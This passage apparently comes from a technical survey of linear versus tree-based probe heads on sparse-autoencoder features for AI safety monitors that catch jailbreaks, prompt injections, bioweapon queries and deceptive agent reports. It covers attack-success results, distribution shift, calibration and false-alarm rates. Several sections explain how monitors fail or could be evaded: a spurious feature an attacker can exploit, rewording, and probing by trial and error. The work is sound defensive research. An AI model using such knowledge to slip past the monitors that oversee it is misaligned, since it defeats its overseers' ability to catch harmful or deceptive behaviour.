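The case for a nonlinear head also depends on how much room for improvement the linear probe leaves. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the linear probe was already nearly perfect on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Oldfield and colleagues suggest building polynomials from SAE features, mainly because products of raw activation entries are hard to interpret. The quadratic probe for deception partly tested this idea, but there is still no such test for harmful prompts.

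### AlignTree's forest reads other probes

*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) uses a tree ensemble to detect harmful prompts. The ensemble's inputs are scores from two kinds of probe on raw activations, not SAE features.

One kind measures how far an activation points along the refusal direction, which is a difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The team chose this direction because the model refuses less when it is removed and more when it is added. Each layer gives one score, taken at the last token.

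The other kind comes from nonlinear support vector machines, which score an activation by its similarity to training examples. The team trained one for each layer at each of eight token positions and kept the most accurate, half as many as there are layers. For a model with 32 layers, that means training 256 machines and keeping 16, and the forest then has 48 columns. The forest consists of 50 trees with a maximum depth of six.

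The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without AlignTree and with it.

| Language model | Malware requests | Prompt injection | PAIR jailbreaks | AutoDAN jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 91 → 4 | 50 → 41 | 51 → 6 | 48 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 → 5 | 43 → 18 | 14 → 9 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 → 10 | 50 → 40 | 36 → 10 | 6 → 1 |

The forest's training data included other examples of PAIR and AutoDAN jailbreaks but no set of prompt injections, which may be why it stopped fewer prompt injections. AlignTree added no refusals of harmless prompts, but the harmless prompts tested were common-sense and science questions that don't resemble attacks.

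Goren and colleagues tested whether nonlinearity helps by replacing the support vector machines with linear ones. On Qwen, this raised the share of malware requests that succeeded from 4% to 61%. On Gemma, the linear version did better, letting through 8% of malware requests instead of 10%, and 29% of prompt injections instead of 40%. Both versions fed their scores into a random forest, so the test doesn't show whether the forest itself helps. Its inputs are already probe scores, and logistic regression might combine them just as well.

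### Decision trees on bioweapons prompts

For hazardous knowledge, the only direct comparison of trees and a linear head on SAE features is a preliminary 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts about biology and tested them on other synthetic sets and one set of human prompts. Trees of depth five did best among the trees on validation data. These trees had lower AUCs than logistic regression, but trees on SAE features beat trees on raw activations. The second result fits the prediction that trees benefit when each column has its own meaning.

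A single tree is a weak stand-in for a boosted ensemble, though. A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves, so it can assign only 32 different scores across all prompts, each based on five features or fewer, while logistic regression can add up evidence from hundreds of features.

Whether SAE features or raw activations performed better depended on the pooling method. With maximum pooling over the whole prompt, logistic regression on SAE features matched or beat raw activations on the synthetic prompts. On the human prompts, last-token values worked better. Maximum pooling gives each prompt about 100 times as many active features, and the team suspects this let the classifier overfit the synthetic data.

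On prompts translated into other languages or encodings, logistic regression on SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 on raw activations. Including extra biology text in the SAE's training data also helped, as did using the same conversation format for the language model, the SAE and the classifier. Where SAE features did worse than raw activations, adding a score based on the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct eliminated the difference.

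The classifier also relied on a spurious feature that fired on formatting instructions. This feature counted strongly towards "harmless" because such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts in the synthetic data. It was active in 10% to 15% of prompts in three synthetic sets. When the team removed it and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets but hardly changed on the human one. A team that validated only on synthetic prompts would therefore have had a good reason to keep the feature. Bricken and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this correlation to mislead classifiers on both SAE features and raw activations.

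### Dangerous proteins and genes

More recent work has moved from prompts to models of biology, still using linear probes on SAE features. *VFUSE* (2026) uses an SAE on RFdiffusion3, a protein design model, to detect virulent proteins, which help pathogens cause disease. At one layer, the probe's AUC was 0.054 higher with SAE features than with raw activations. The training and test sets contained different protein families, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising relatives of the training proteins.

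*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) tests linear probes on the raw activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The probes had an AUC of 0.83 for bacterial virulence genes and 0.89 for genes that make microbes resistant to drugs. As an alternative to training a probe, the study also searches 32,768 SAE features for ones that fire more strongly on these genes.

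These models would be good for comparing a linear head with boosted trees, because whether a gene contributes to virulence doesn't depend on who is asking.

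## What happens when the inputs change after training?

On ordinary tabular data, boosted trees and linear models both lose accuracy when the data change after training, but boosted trees usually remain more accurate. Pooled SAE features have an additional weakness because the length of a text changes what a column means. A tree that splits on whether a feature fired can therefore lose all the information in that column.

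### Values outside the training range

A linear head adds $w_j z_j$ for each feature, so its score keeps growing if a feature fires more strongly than it ever did in training. A tree only tests whether the value is above a threshold. If $t$ is the highest threshold the trees use for a feature, and all other features stay the same, then

$$s_{\text{linear}} = b + wz, \qquad s_{\text{tree}} = c \ \text{ for every } z > t$$

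where $b$ and $c$ are constants.

Suppose a feature ranged from 0 to 6 in training and has a weight of 0.5 in the linear head, so it never added more than 3 to the log-odds. If the feature reaches 40 on a garbled text, the linear head adds 20, which outweighs almost any other evidence. Trees whose highest threshold for this feature is 5 treat 40 the same as 6. A GAM fitted by the explainable boosting machine also levels off, because its curves are step functions that stay flat after the last step.

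Flat scores help when extreme values are errors. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) tests models that estimate one measurement from other sensors, some of which give corrupted readings. XGBoost had the best average rank under corruption (2.3) and CatBoost came second (2.6), although neither had any special protection against it. The paper attributes this to how tree models work, and flat scores are probably part of the reason.

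Flat predictions cause errors when larger inputs should produce larger outputs. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned maths problems into tables in which a program computes each answer from the columns. They trained models on the rows with smaller answers and tested them on the 20% of rows with the largest answers. On 100 grade-school problems with 102 training rows each, four tree ensembles got at most 0.2% of the answers right, because their predictions level off at the largest answer in the training data. Ordinary linear regression got 14.7% right.

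Trees' inability to extrapolate matters less in classification than in regression, since no probability can exceed 1. But if the training set contains only mild cases of harm, trees may give a blatant case the same score as a mild one. Raising the alarm threshold above that score would then stop the probe from flagging either.

A linear probe can get the same protection against extreme values if a team caps each feature at its largest training value before applying the weight. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) describes a similar limit for trees that predict with straight lines instead of constant scores. The method records the range of each line's input during training and, for any input outside that range, uses the prediction at the nearest end. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) warns that without such limits, lines like these can extrapolate aggressively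 and with unjustified confidence.

### Longer texts

Suppose a feature fires by chance on 1 token in 1,000, whatever the text is about. With maximum pooling, its column is nonzero in a harmless text of $T$ tokens with probability

$$1 - 0.999^T$$

This is 9.5% for 100 tokens and 99.3% for 5,000.

Suppose also that 60% of harmful texts contain something that makes the feature fire, in addition to any chance activations, and that the strength of an activation is unrelated to its cause. If the training texts have 100 tokens each and half are harmful, 87% of the texts in which the feature fires are harmful. A tree that splits on whether the feature fired learns to give those texts an 87% probability of being harmful. In 5,000-token texts with the same mix, the feature fires in almost every text, and only 50.1% of the texts in which it fires are harmful. The tree still gives nearly all the 5,000-token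 texts a probability of 87%.

A linear weight on an on/off column produces the same error. With other kinds of pooling, the effect depends on how the column's values change with length. In the table below, the strengths of chance activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a real sign of harm produces one activation of strength 5.

| Column | Average value from chance: 100 → 5,000 tokens | Added by the real activation: 100 → 5,000 tokens |
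|---|---|---|
| On/off | 0.10 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.10 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 2.8 |
| Sum | 0.10 → 5.0 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| Mean | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.05 → 0.001 |

With a weight of 1 on the maximum, the average harmless text gains 2.1 in log-odds just by being longer, but the real activation still adds 2.8. The sum drifts more, and its standard deviation grows from 0.4 to 3.2, so the extra 5 from the real activation is harder to detect. The mean doesn't drift, but it dilutes the real activation fiftyfold. A probe with many features adds up their drifts, though drifts from features with positive weights partly cancel those from features with negative weights.

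In this second example, a tree can do well too, because real activations are stronger than most chance ones. If it splits at 3 instead of just above 0, chance activations exceed the threshold in 0.5% of the short texts and 22% of the long ones.

One remedy is to cut long texts into windows as long as the training texts, score each window, and use the highest score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) applies a softer version to raw activations, averaging a probe's scores over a sliding window and taking the highest average. With separate windows, each column keeps the meaning it had in training, but a long text has more chances to raise a false alarm. A 5,000-token text has 50 windows of 100 tokens. If each harmless window has an independent 1% chance of setting off the alarm, about 40% of harmless long texts will do so. Lowering that to 1% requires a rate of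 about 0.02% per window. Cutting the text also separates evidence that belongs together, such as a failed tool call early in a transcript and a false report of success at the end.

A team can also train on texts of mixed lengths, so that the trees can learn higher thresholds or ignore columns that long texts fill up. If the team adds the text's length as a column, trees can use a different threshold for long texts, whereas a linear head can only add or subtract a fixed amount per token. With either approach, the trees still learn nothing about texts longer than any in training. Kramár and colleagues also found that long training texts take a lot of compute to process.

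### Do trees lose more than linear models?

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes/no prediction tasks. The test data came from a different group than the training data, such as another region, school or type of insurance. No method consistently beat boosted trees after the shift. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the performance gap between familiar and shifted data mainly by doing worse on familiar data. None of the 19 methods was a linear model, though.

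Accuracy before the shift had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy after it, across all models and tasks. Part of that correlation may come from some tasks being easier than others, so it is weak evidence that the best model before a shift is also the best after it.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined this relationship within each task, comparing 22 methods, including logistic regression and tree ensembles, with 200 settings for each. The researchers also estimated how much of XGBoost's loss came from a change in how the columns relate to the label, rather than from a different mix of inputs. The last column below shows how much of the variation in accuracy on the new data is explained by a straight-line fit on accuracy on the old data.

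| Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to a changed relationship | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
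| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |

Models that did well before the shift usually did well after it when only the mix of inputs changed, but their earlier accuracy predicted their later accuracy much less well when the relationship between inputs and labels changed. Tree ensembles were competitive on the new data in six of the seven cases, but they lost about as much accuracy as the other methods. Liu and colleagues conclude that the trees' advantage may simply come from fitting the original data better.

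Results are similar when the data changes over time. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) trained models on older rows of eight industrial tables and tested them on newer ones. XGBoost beat the linear model on all eight, with an average rank of 2.9 against 8.8. But its lead over neural networks was smaller than with random splits, which suggests that some of what it learns holds only for a particular period. These tables have at least 20,000 rows, so the result is weak evidence about how XGBoost would perform for a safety team with 1,000.

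An additive model with a few interactions may hold up better than boosted trees. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed a connected region of inputs from each training set and tested models on that region. Their model, which sums smooth curves and pairwise surfaces, lost less performance than LightGBM on 18 of 22 regression datasets, with a median difference in $R^2$ of 0.12. The removed regions lay within the range of the training data, so the experiment tested how well models fill gaps, not how they handle larger values. The advantage may come more from smoothness than from additivity. If so, the explainable boosting machine wouldn't share it, because it uses step functions.

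Tabular foundation models also do worse when the inputs change. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks, and all lost between 0.003 and 0.060 in AUC after the shift. *Beyond IID* found that such models do worse than tuned trees and neural networks when the test rows come from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital.

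The results on ordinary tabular data therefore don't suggest that trees lose more performance than linear models when the inputs change. On SAE features, however, XGBoost lost most of its advantage on the shifted test sets of Dugan and colleagues. This may be because the relationship between features and label differs between sources of text, as it does between states in the income data, but with only one SAE study this is a guess.

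How a team splits its own data can determine which head seems best. On two grouped tables in *Beyond IID*, rankings from random splits only partly matched those from proper grouped splits, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.60. A safety team should therefore hold out whole families of jailbreaks or whole data sources. When the data drift over time, the newest labels are also valuable for training. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that reserving the newest rows for validation made models worse on later data, partly because this kept the rows most similar to that data out of training.

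### New languages and synthetic training data

A feature that fires in English may not fire in another language, as Kantamneni and colleagues saw with "living room". The effect on each head depends on the interactions it has learned. In the earlier example with pathogens and aerosols, a tree gives log-odds of +2 when both features fire, and an additive model gives −3. If the aerosol feature doesn't fire on a French prompt, both models give −4. The tree's log-odds fall by 6 and the additive model's by only 1 because the tree had gained more from the interaction in English, but the tree is no worse on the French prompt.

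A sign reversal is more dangerous. In the earlier example, an agent honestly reports a failed tool. If it writes the report in French and the feature for mentioning a failure doesn't fire, a tree's estimate of deception jumps from 5% to 95%, while an additive model's stays at 50%.

Synthetic training texts cause problems when they contain patterns that real texts lack, or when they are more uniform in length and format, as Goodfire's were. Trees can learn combinations of artificial patterns as well as single ones, so auditing features one at a time may miss some of these combinations.

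A few real labels may help more than a different head. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled examples from the new population to the training data for their income task. Accuracy improved more when they chose examples from the part of the data where the relationship between inputs and income had changed than when they chose at random. Adding a missing column for English proficiency also reduced the accuracy lost between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1, but it made no significant difference in South Dakota.

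### An updated language model under an old SAE

If a company updates its language model but keeps the old SAE, the encoder receives activations that it wasn't trained on. A change of $\boldsymbol\delta$ in the activation changes the weighted sum for feature $i$ by $\mathbf w_i \cdot \boldsymbol\delta$, where $\mathbf w_i$ is that feature's row of encoder weights. The feature fires only if its input to ReLU is positive.

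Suppose the sum was −0.1 on most tokens and the update raises it by 0.2. The feature now fires at 0.1 on most tokens, so its maximum is above zero in nearly every text. A tree with a threshold just above zero sends all those texts down the "fired" branch, while a linear head with a weight of 0.5 adds only 0.05 to their scores. If the update raised the sum by 20 instead, the linear head would add about 10, but the tree's score would be the same as after the smaller increase. Trees are therefore more sensitive than linear heads to small drifts near a threshold, but less sensitive to large ones.

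A team can detect such changes without labels by running the same texts through the old and new models and comparing how often each feature fires. It can then refit the head on its labelled texts, or train a new SAE if the old one no longer reconstructs the activations well.

### Deliberate manipulation

Small input changes can cause boosted trees to misclassify, as *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) shows with a traffic sign classifier. When a feature value crosses one threshold, a tree's score can change by the full difference between two leaves, and many trees may have thresholds close together.

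Formal verification tries to prove that no change up to a given size can alter a verdict. For a linear head this is easy. If each column may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the score can change by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

If 100 weights each have size 0.2, their sizes sum to 20, so a text that scores 2 above the alarm threshold still triggers the alarm after any change smaller than 0.1 per column. A GAM is also easy to check under a per-column limit, because the worst-case change in its score is the sum of the worst-case changes in its individual curves.

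Each leaf of a single tree covers a box-shaped region of inputs, so the verifier only has to find the nearest box with a different verdict. An ensemble is harder because the verifier has to consider combinations of overlapping boxes, one from each tree. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. Their algorithm instead computes a size of change below which the verdict is certain to hold. It gave tight bounds for boosted models with hundreds of deep trees and ran hundreds of times faster than an earlier exact method.

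*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* notes that verification can remain NP-complete even for trees with one split when the limit on input changes applies to their combined size across columns, so it proposes training ensembles in a form that is efficient to verify. Other researchers have developed robust training, which typically judges each split by its worst result when inputs near the threshold may move across it. This tends to favour splits with few training rows nearby and sometimes reduces accuracy on unchanged inputs.

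Tree scores are flat almost everywhere and jump at the thresholds, so they have no useful gradients. This blocks methods that follow a gradient, but it doesn't protect a monitor from other methods. The exact verification methods search the structure of the trees to find the smallest change that alters a verdict. Anyone who can observe a monitor's decisions can also learn about it by trial and error.

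The guarantees from this research don't transfer directly to safety probes, because they assume an adversary can alter each column by a limited amount. A user can only alter text, and rewording one sentence may change hundreds of SAE features at once, some by far more than the limit. Many combinations of column values may also not correspond to any text. A certificate for the columns can therefore cover impossible inputs and still miss realistic ones. Kramár and colleagues, whose test sets consist of actual prompts, report that their improvements to probes didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

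Maximum pooling makes it possible to guarantee that text added at the end can't cancel an alarm. This requires a model that computes each activation only from the current and earlier tokens, so that added text can't lower any feature's maximum. It also requires a head whose score never falls when a feature's maximum rises. A linear head has this property if none of its weights are negative, and XGBoost can enforce it with monotonic constraints. But such a head can't use any feature as evidence that a text is harmless, and the guarantee doesn't cover rewording. Long harmless texts would also set off more false alarms, because their feature maxima can only grow.

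## Can the scores be trusted as probabilities and at low false-alarm rates?

Boosted trees trained with log loss usually give fairly accurate probabilities on data like their training data. But harm is far rarer in real traffic than in most training sets, so either head's probabilities need correcting before use. At the low false positive rates a large service needs, a test set of a few thousand texts is too small to show which head is better.

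A ranking is enough if a team only wants to read the 100 most suspicious texts each day. Other uses depend on the scores themselves. The polynomial probe of Oldfield and colleagues stops early when its linear part gives a score close to 0 or 1, so it would stop too soon if those scores were too extreme. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of a probe and a second language model, which works best if both scores are on the same scale. If missing a harmful text is 1,000 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one, the team should review every text whose probability of harm is above about 0.1%, which requires accurate probabilities.

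### Measuring calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts texts into bins by predicted probability, often ten, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of positives:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ texts fall in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average prediction, and $\bar y_b$ is the share that are positive. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the label:

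$$\text{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. A classifier can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. If 1% of texts are harmful and it gives every text a probability of 1%, its ECE is 0 but its AUC is 0.5. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on tabular data, and a model that always predicts the overall share of positives had the best average rank on a measure closely related to ECE.

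ECE also barely reflects errors among the alarms when alarms are rare. Suppose 1% of texts get a prediction of 90%, but only 1% of those texts are harmful. This error adds just 0.009 to the ECE, so a team should check calibration among the alarms separately. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) prefer measures like the Brier score, which reflect both calibration and how well a classifier separates the classes. Log loss does this too and penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A harmful text given a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9, while the Brier score for a single text can't exceed 1.

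### Two opposite distortions

Boosted trees' reputation for poor probabilities comes largely from Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (2005). They trained ten kinds of classifier on 4,000 rows from each of eight tables and used another 1,000 for calibration. Logistic regression was well calibrated even before that step. Boosted trees were underconfident, with almost all their predictions in the middle of the range. Random forests had a milder form of the same problem on several tables. A forest averages its trees' predictions, so a single tree that wrongly predicts more than 0 keeps the forest from predicting 0.

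The study tested two repairs, both of which learn a function from old scores to new probabilities on held-out data. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the classifier's output $f$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(af+c)}}$$

Platt scaling has only two parameters, $a$ and $c$, and it softens the labels to avoid overfitting. With $N_1$ positive examples, the target for each one is $(N_1+1)/(N_1+2)$ instead of 1, so if there were 50 confirmed cases of deception, each would have a target of about 0.98.

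Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls. It sorts the examples by score and merges neighbouring groups whose shares of positives are in the wrong order. If three groups of equal size have shares of 20%, 40% and 30%, it merges the last two into one group at 35%. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression on boosted trees with fewer than about 1,000 calibration examples, and the two methods practically tied with more. After calibration, boosted trees were among the best of the ten classifiers.

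The underconfidence came from AdaBoost, an older boosting method that outputs a weighted vote of its trees. XGBoost normally minimises log loss and outputs log-odds, so it shouldn't have this fault. In a companion paper, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also tested boosting with log loss. The table shows the average log loss on the same eight problems.

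| | AdaBoost, uncorrected | AdaBoost, Platt scaling | AdaBoost, isotonic regression | Boosting with log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with one split | 0.607 | 0.464 | 0.466 | 0.491 |
| Full decision trees | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.499 |

Training on log loss worked nearly as well as correcting AdaBoost when the trees had only one split. It did slightly worse than uncorrected AdaBoost with full trees, because they soon separated the training classes perfectly and made the predictions overconfident by pushing them toward 0 and 1.

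XGBoost usually falls between these cases. Its trees are shallower than fully grown trees, and its learning rate and leaf penalty limit how extreme the scores become. Overconfidence is still likely with 1,000 texts and thousands of SAE features, because any flexible model can separate so few texts perfectly, and so can logistic regression if its penalty is too weak.

### Newer results on boosted trees, GAMs and foundation models

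Recent boosted models often need little recalibration. One way to check calibration is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the model's log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means overconfidence. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports slopes of 1.00 to 1.02 in one set of results and 0.91 to 1.08 in another. Platt scaling made calibration slightly worse in the second set, widening the range to 0.87 to 1.14.

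Manokhin and Grønhaug found something similar on the yes/no tasks of TabArena. The foundation model TabICL had the best average rank by log loss (2.5), followed by CatBoost (3.8). TabPFN v2 and the explainable boosting machine, a GAM, were within one rank of CatBoost. All the others, including XGBoost, were at least two ranks further back. Log loss also depends on how well a model separates the classes, so XGBoost's lower rank doesn't prove that it was badly calibrated.

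Recalibration rarely improved the log loss of TabICL, CatBoost or the explainable boosting machine. Across all 21 classifiers, Platt scaling helped in only 49.8% of cases. Beta calibration helped in 67.1%. This method, which Kull, Filho and Flach (2017) introduced in *Beta calibration*, corrects high and low probabilities separately:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = c + a\ln p - b\ln(1-p)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, this is Platt scaling applied to the log-odds. Some of the harm from recalibration may have come from holding out calibration data, which left fewer rows for training. This effect would be larger for a team with 1,000 labels.

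Berta and colleagues compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. Methods that fit a smooth curve did better than methods based on bins, and XGBoost and other general-purpose models were not competitive as calibrators.

### Probes that predict whether code is correct

All of that evidence comes from ordinary tables or images. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) measured the calibration of probes on a related task, predicting from raw activations whether a program written by a language model would pass its tests. XGBoost and a small neural network ranked the programs about equally well. For one model on the LiveCodeBench benchmark, their AUCs were 0.903 and 0.906.

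The thesis measures calibration with the Brier skill score, $1 - \text{Brier}/\text{Brier}_0$, where $\text{Brier}_0$ is the score of a constant prediction equal to the share of correct programs. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that only matches the constant scores 0. The best XGBoost probes scored between 0.35 and 0.48 on LiveCodeBench, depending on the language model. On the harder BigCodeBench, some scored below 0. One of these had an AUC of 0.64 and a skill score of −0.03, so it ranked programs better than chance but gave worse probabilities than the constant.

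Klassert reports skill scores only for XGBoost, so we can't tell from the thesis which head is better calibrated. On a separate test set, the XGBoost probe scored 0.589, compared with 0.377 for an earlier method that used Platt scaling. That method applied Platt scaling to other confidence scores, so we can't infer whether it would have improved the probe.

Another of Klassert's experiments shows how training choices can distort probabilities. An XGBoost probe scored single tokens, about 1.5% of which were faulty, to find faulty lines of code. To balance the classes, Klassert weighted each faulty token about 66 times as heavily as a correct one. The probe's AUC for lines was 0.73, but its F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.04. Klassert attributes the low F1 score to overlapping scores, but the weighting probably contributed. It multiplies the predicted odds by about 66, so a prediction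 of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 1.5%. Klassert tried thresholds up to 0.9, which corresponds to a real probability of only 12%, and the best F1 score was 0.07.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

Undoing such a weight is easy, because multiplying the odds by 66 adds $\ln 66 \approx 4.2$ to the log-odds, and the team can subtract it again. The same correction works when harm is rarer in use than in training. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of harm are the log-odds before reading the text plus the evidence from the text. If the share of harmful texts changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and the evidence keeps its meaning, only the first part changes:

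$$s' = s + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose half the training texts were harmful, but only 1 in 10,000 is harmful in use. The shift in log-odds is then −9.2, so a text with a predicted probability of 99% goes from log-odds of 4.6 to −4.6, a probability of 1%. The shift is the same for every text, so it doesn't change the ranking or improve the trade-off between catching harmful texts and raising false alarms.

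The correction magnifies calibration errors at the extremes. After the shift, a text has a 50% probability of harm only if its original log-odds were 9.2, which is a probability of 99.99%. If the head was overconfident with a slope of 0.8, the true log-odds were 7.4, and the text's real probability after the shift is 14%. A balanced test set of 1,000 texts can't reveal this error, because it takes far more texts to distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%. In a random forest, if every tree gives a text a probability of 1, its log-odds are infinite and no shift can lower them.

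The correction fails if the harmful or harmless texts themselves change, as in the shifts of the previous section, or if the definition of harm changes. Oldfield and colleagues applied their WildGuardMix probes to ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic. The linear probe flagged 12.5% of the acceptable prompts, and only 33% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. They attribute these errors mainly to different labelling rules. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for a love story in which the girl dies as acceptable, but the nonlinear probes flagged it. Lowering every score by the same amount can't correct for a difference in labelling rules.

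### A million messages a day

Even a perfectly calibrated probe can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, 100 of them harmful, and the probe catches 90 of those.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Harmful messages caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

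Catching more harm barely changes the share of alarms that are real, shown in the last column. At a false positive rate of 1%, catching 95 harmful messages instead of 90 would raise that share only from 0.89% to 0.94%, while halving the false alarms would nearly double it. Dugan and colleagues compared trees and linear heads at a false positive rate of 5%, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day here.

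A false-alarm rate of 1% can still be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second monitor that uses more compute, which then processes about 1% of the traffic. If each alarm blocks a user or goes to a human reviewer, the probe needs a much stricter threshold.

### Too few false alarms to compare

Strict thresholds are hard to test because they produce so few false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 2,000 harmless texts produce two on average. If a head raises two, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.012% to 0.36%, which is 120 to 3,600 false alarms a day for the service above. Even a head with no false alarms on the 2,000 texts could have a true rate of 0.15%.

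To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, a team needs about 100 false alarms and therefore about 100,000 harmless texts. Ordinary traffic can supply them, because almost all of it is harmless. In the example, a million unlabelled messages would contain only 100 harmful ones. If the team counted every alarm as false, its estimate would be 9% too high when the true rate is 0.1%, but nearly double the true rate when that is 0.01%, so someone has to read the flagged messages.

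Catch rates are uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues' probe caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 1%, so the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 9% to 34%.

When two heads score the same texts, a paired test uses the data better than comparing two separate intervals. McNemar's test looks only at the texts on which the heads disagree. Suppose they are tested on 200 harmful texts, with these invented results:

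| | XGBoost catches | XGBoost misses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head catches | 155 | 5 |
| Linear head misses | 15 | 25 |

XGBoost catches 170 texts and the linear head 160. They disagree on 20 texts, of which XGBoost catches 15 and the linear head 5. If the heads were equally good, each would be equally likely to catch any text they disagree on, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of 4%. A test that ignored the fact that both heads scored the same texts would give 19%.

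The same test can't separate the heads by their false alarms on 2,000 harmless texts. To reach the usual 5% level, the heads must disagree on at least six texts, even if the same head is wrong every time. If each head raises about two false alarms, they can disagree on at most about four.

McNemar's test also treats the thresholds as fixed, so the team should set them on other data. A threshold that allows exactly two false alarms among 2,000 harmless texts can have an actual false positive rate from about 0.03% to 0.36%, so two heads that both seem to have a rate of 0.1% may differ widely. The team can account for this uncertainty with a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws new validation and test sets from its own texts with replacement, keeps both heads' scores for each text together, and recalculates the thresholds and the difference in catch rates each time. If many texts come from the same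 source or jailbreak family, the team should draw whole sources or families instead of single texts. Resampling can't make up for a shortage of harmless texts, though, because the thresholds would still depend on the same few high-scoring ones.

### Tied scores

Small tree ensembles add another problem at strict thresholds, because they give many texts exactly the same score. A tree's output depends only on which side of each split a value falls, and most SAE features are zero. Suppose the trees use 50 features, each active in 1% of texts independently, with one split just above zero for each. About 61% of texts then have none of these features active and get the same score. Another 31% have exactly one active, so over 90% of texts share at most 51 scores.

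Ties affect the alarms only when they are among the highest scores. Suppose the highest score goes to 60 of 100 harmful texts and 6 of 2,000 harmless ones, all because the same feature fired. The team wants a false positive rate of 0.1%, which allows two false alarms. It can set a threshold that flags all 66 texts, which gives a false positive rate of 0.3%, or one that flags none. Software that draws a straight line between these two points will report that the probe catches 20% of harmful texts at a 0.1% false positive rate, but the team could reach that only by flagging a random third of the tied texts.

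A linear head would rank the 66 texts by how strongly the feature fired, along with any other features that have nonzero weights. If harmful texts tend to activate the feature more strongly, the linear head could catch far more than 20 of them with two false alarms. If the strength is only noise, the head would do no better on average than picking at random. Ensembles produce fewer ties when they have more trees and several thresholds per feature, or when they use the denser tables from small SAEs.

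Isotonic regression can create ties even for a linear head, because it fits a step function and gives every score on the same step the same probability. Platt scaling keeps scores distinct as long as $a$ is positive. A team using isotonic regression can avoid the problem by setting its alarm threshold on the original scores and using the calibrated ones only as probabilities.

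## Can a person still audit the classifier?

A person can audit a linear head or a GAM on SAE features one feature at a time. With a boosted ensemble, software can compute how much each feature contributed to a score, but that contribution depends on the rest of the text, so nobody can infer the overall rule from it. Auditing any head also requires good descriptions of its features, because even a simple rule is unclear if the feature it uses is badly described.

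### Four tasks for an auditor

Suppose a probe blocks a request from a security researcher, who complains. An auditor would want to list the reasons for that decision and see the general rule behind it. If one reason is a feature that shouldn't count, the auditor would also want to remove it and predict how removing it would change other decisions. The table compares four heads on these tasks, with the ensemble set to 150 trees of depth six.

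| | Reasons for one decision | Global rule | Removing a feature | Predicting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | One product per active feature | One weight per feature | Set its weight to zero | Subtract the product |
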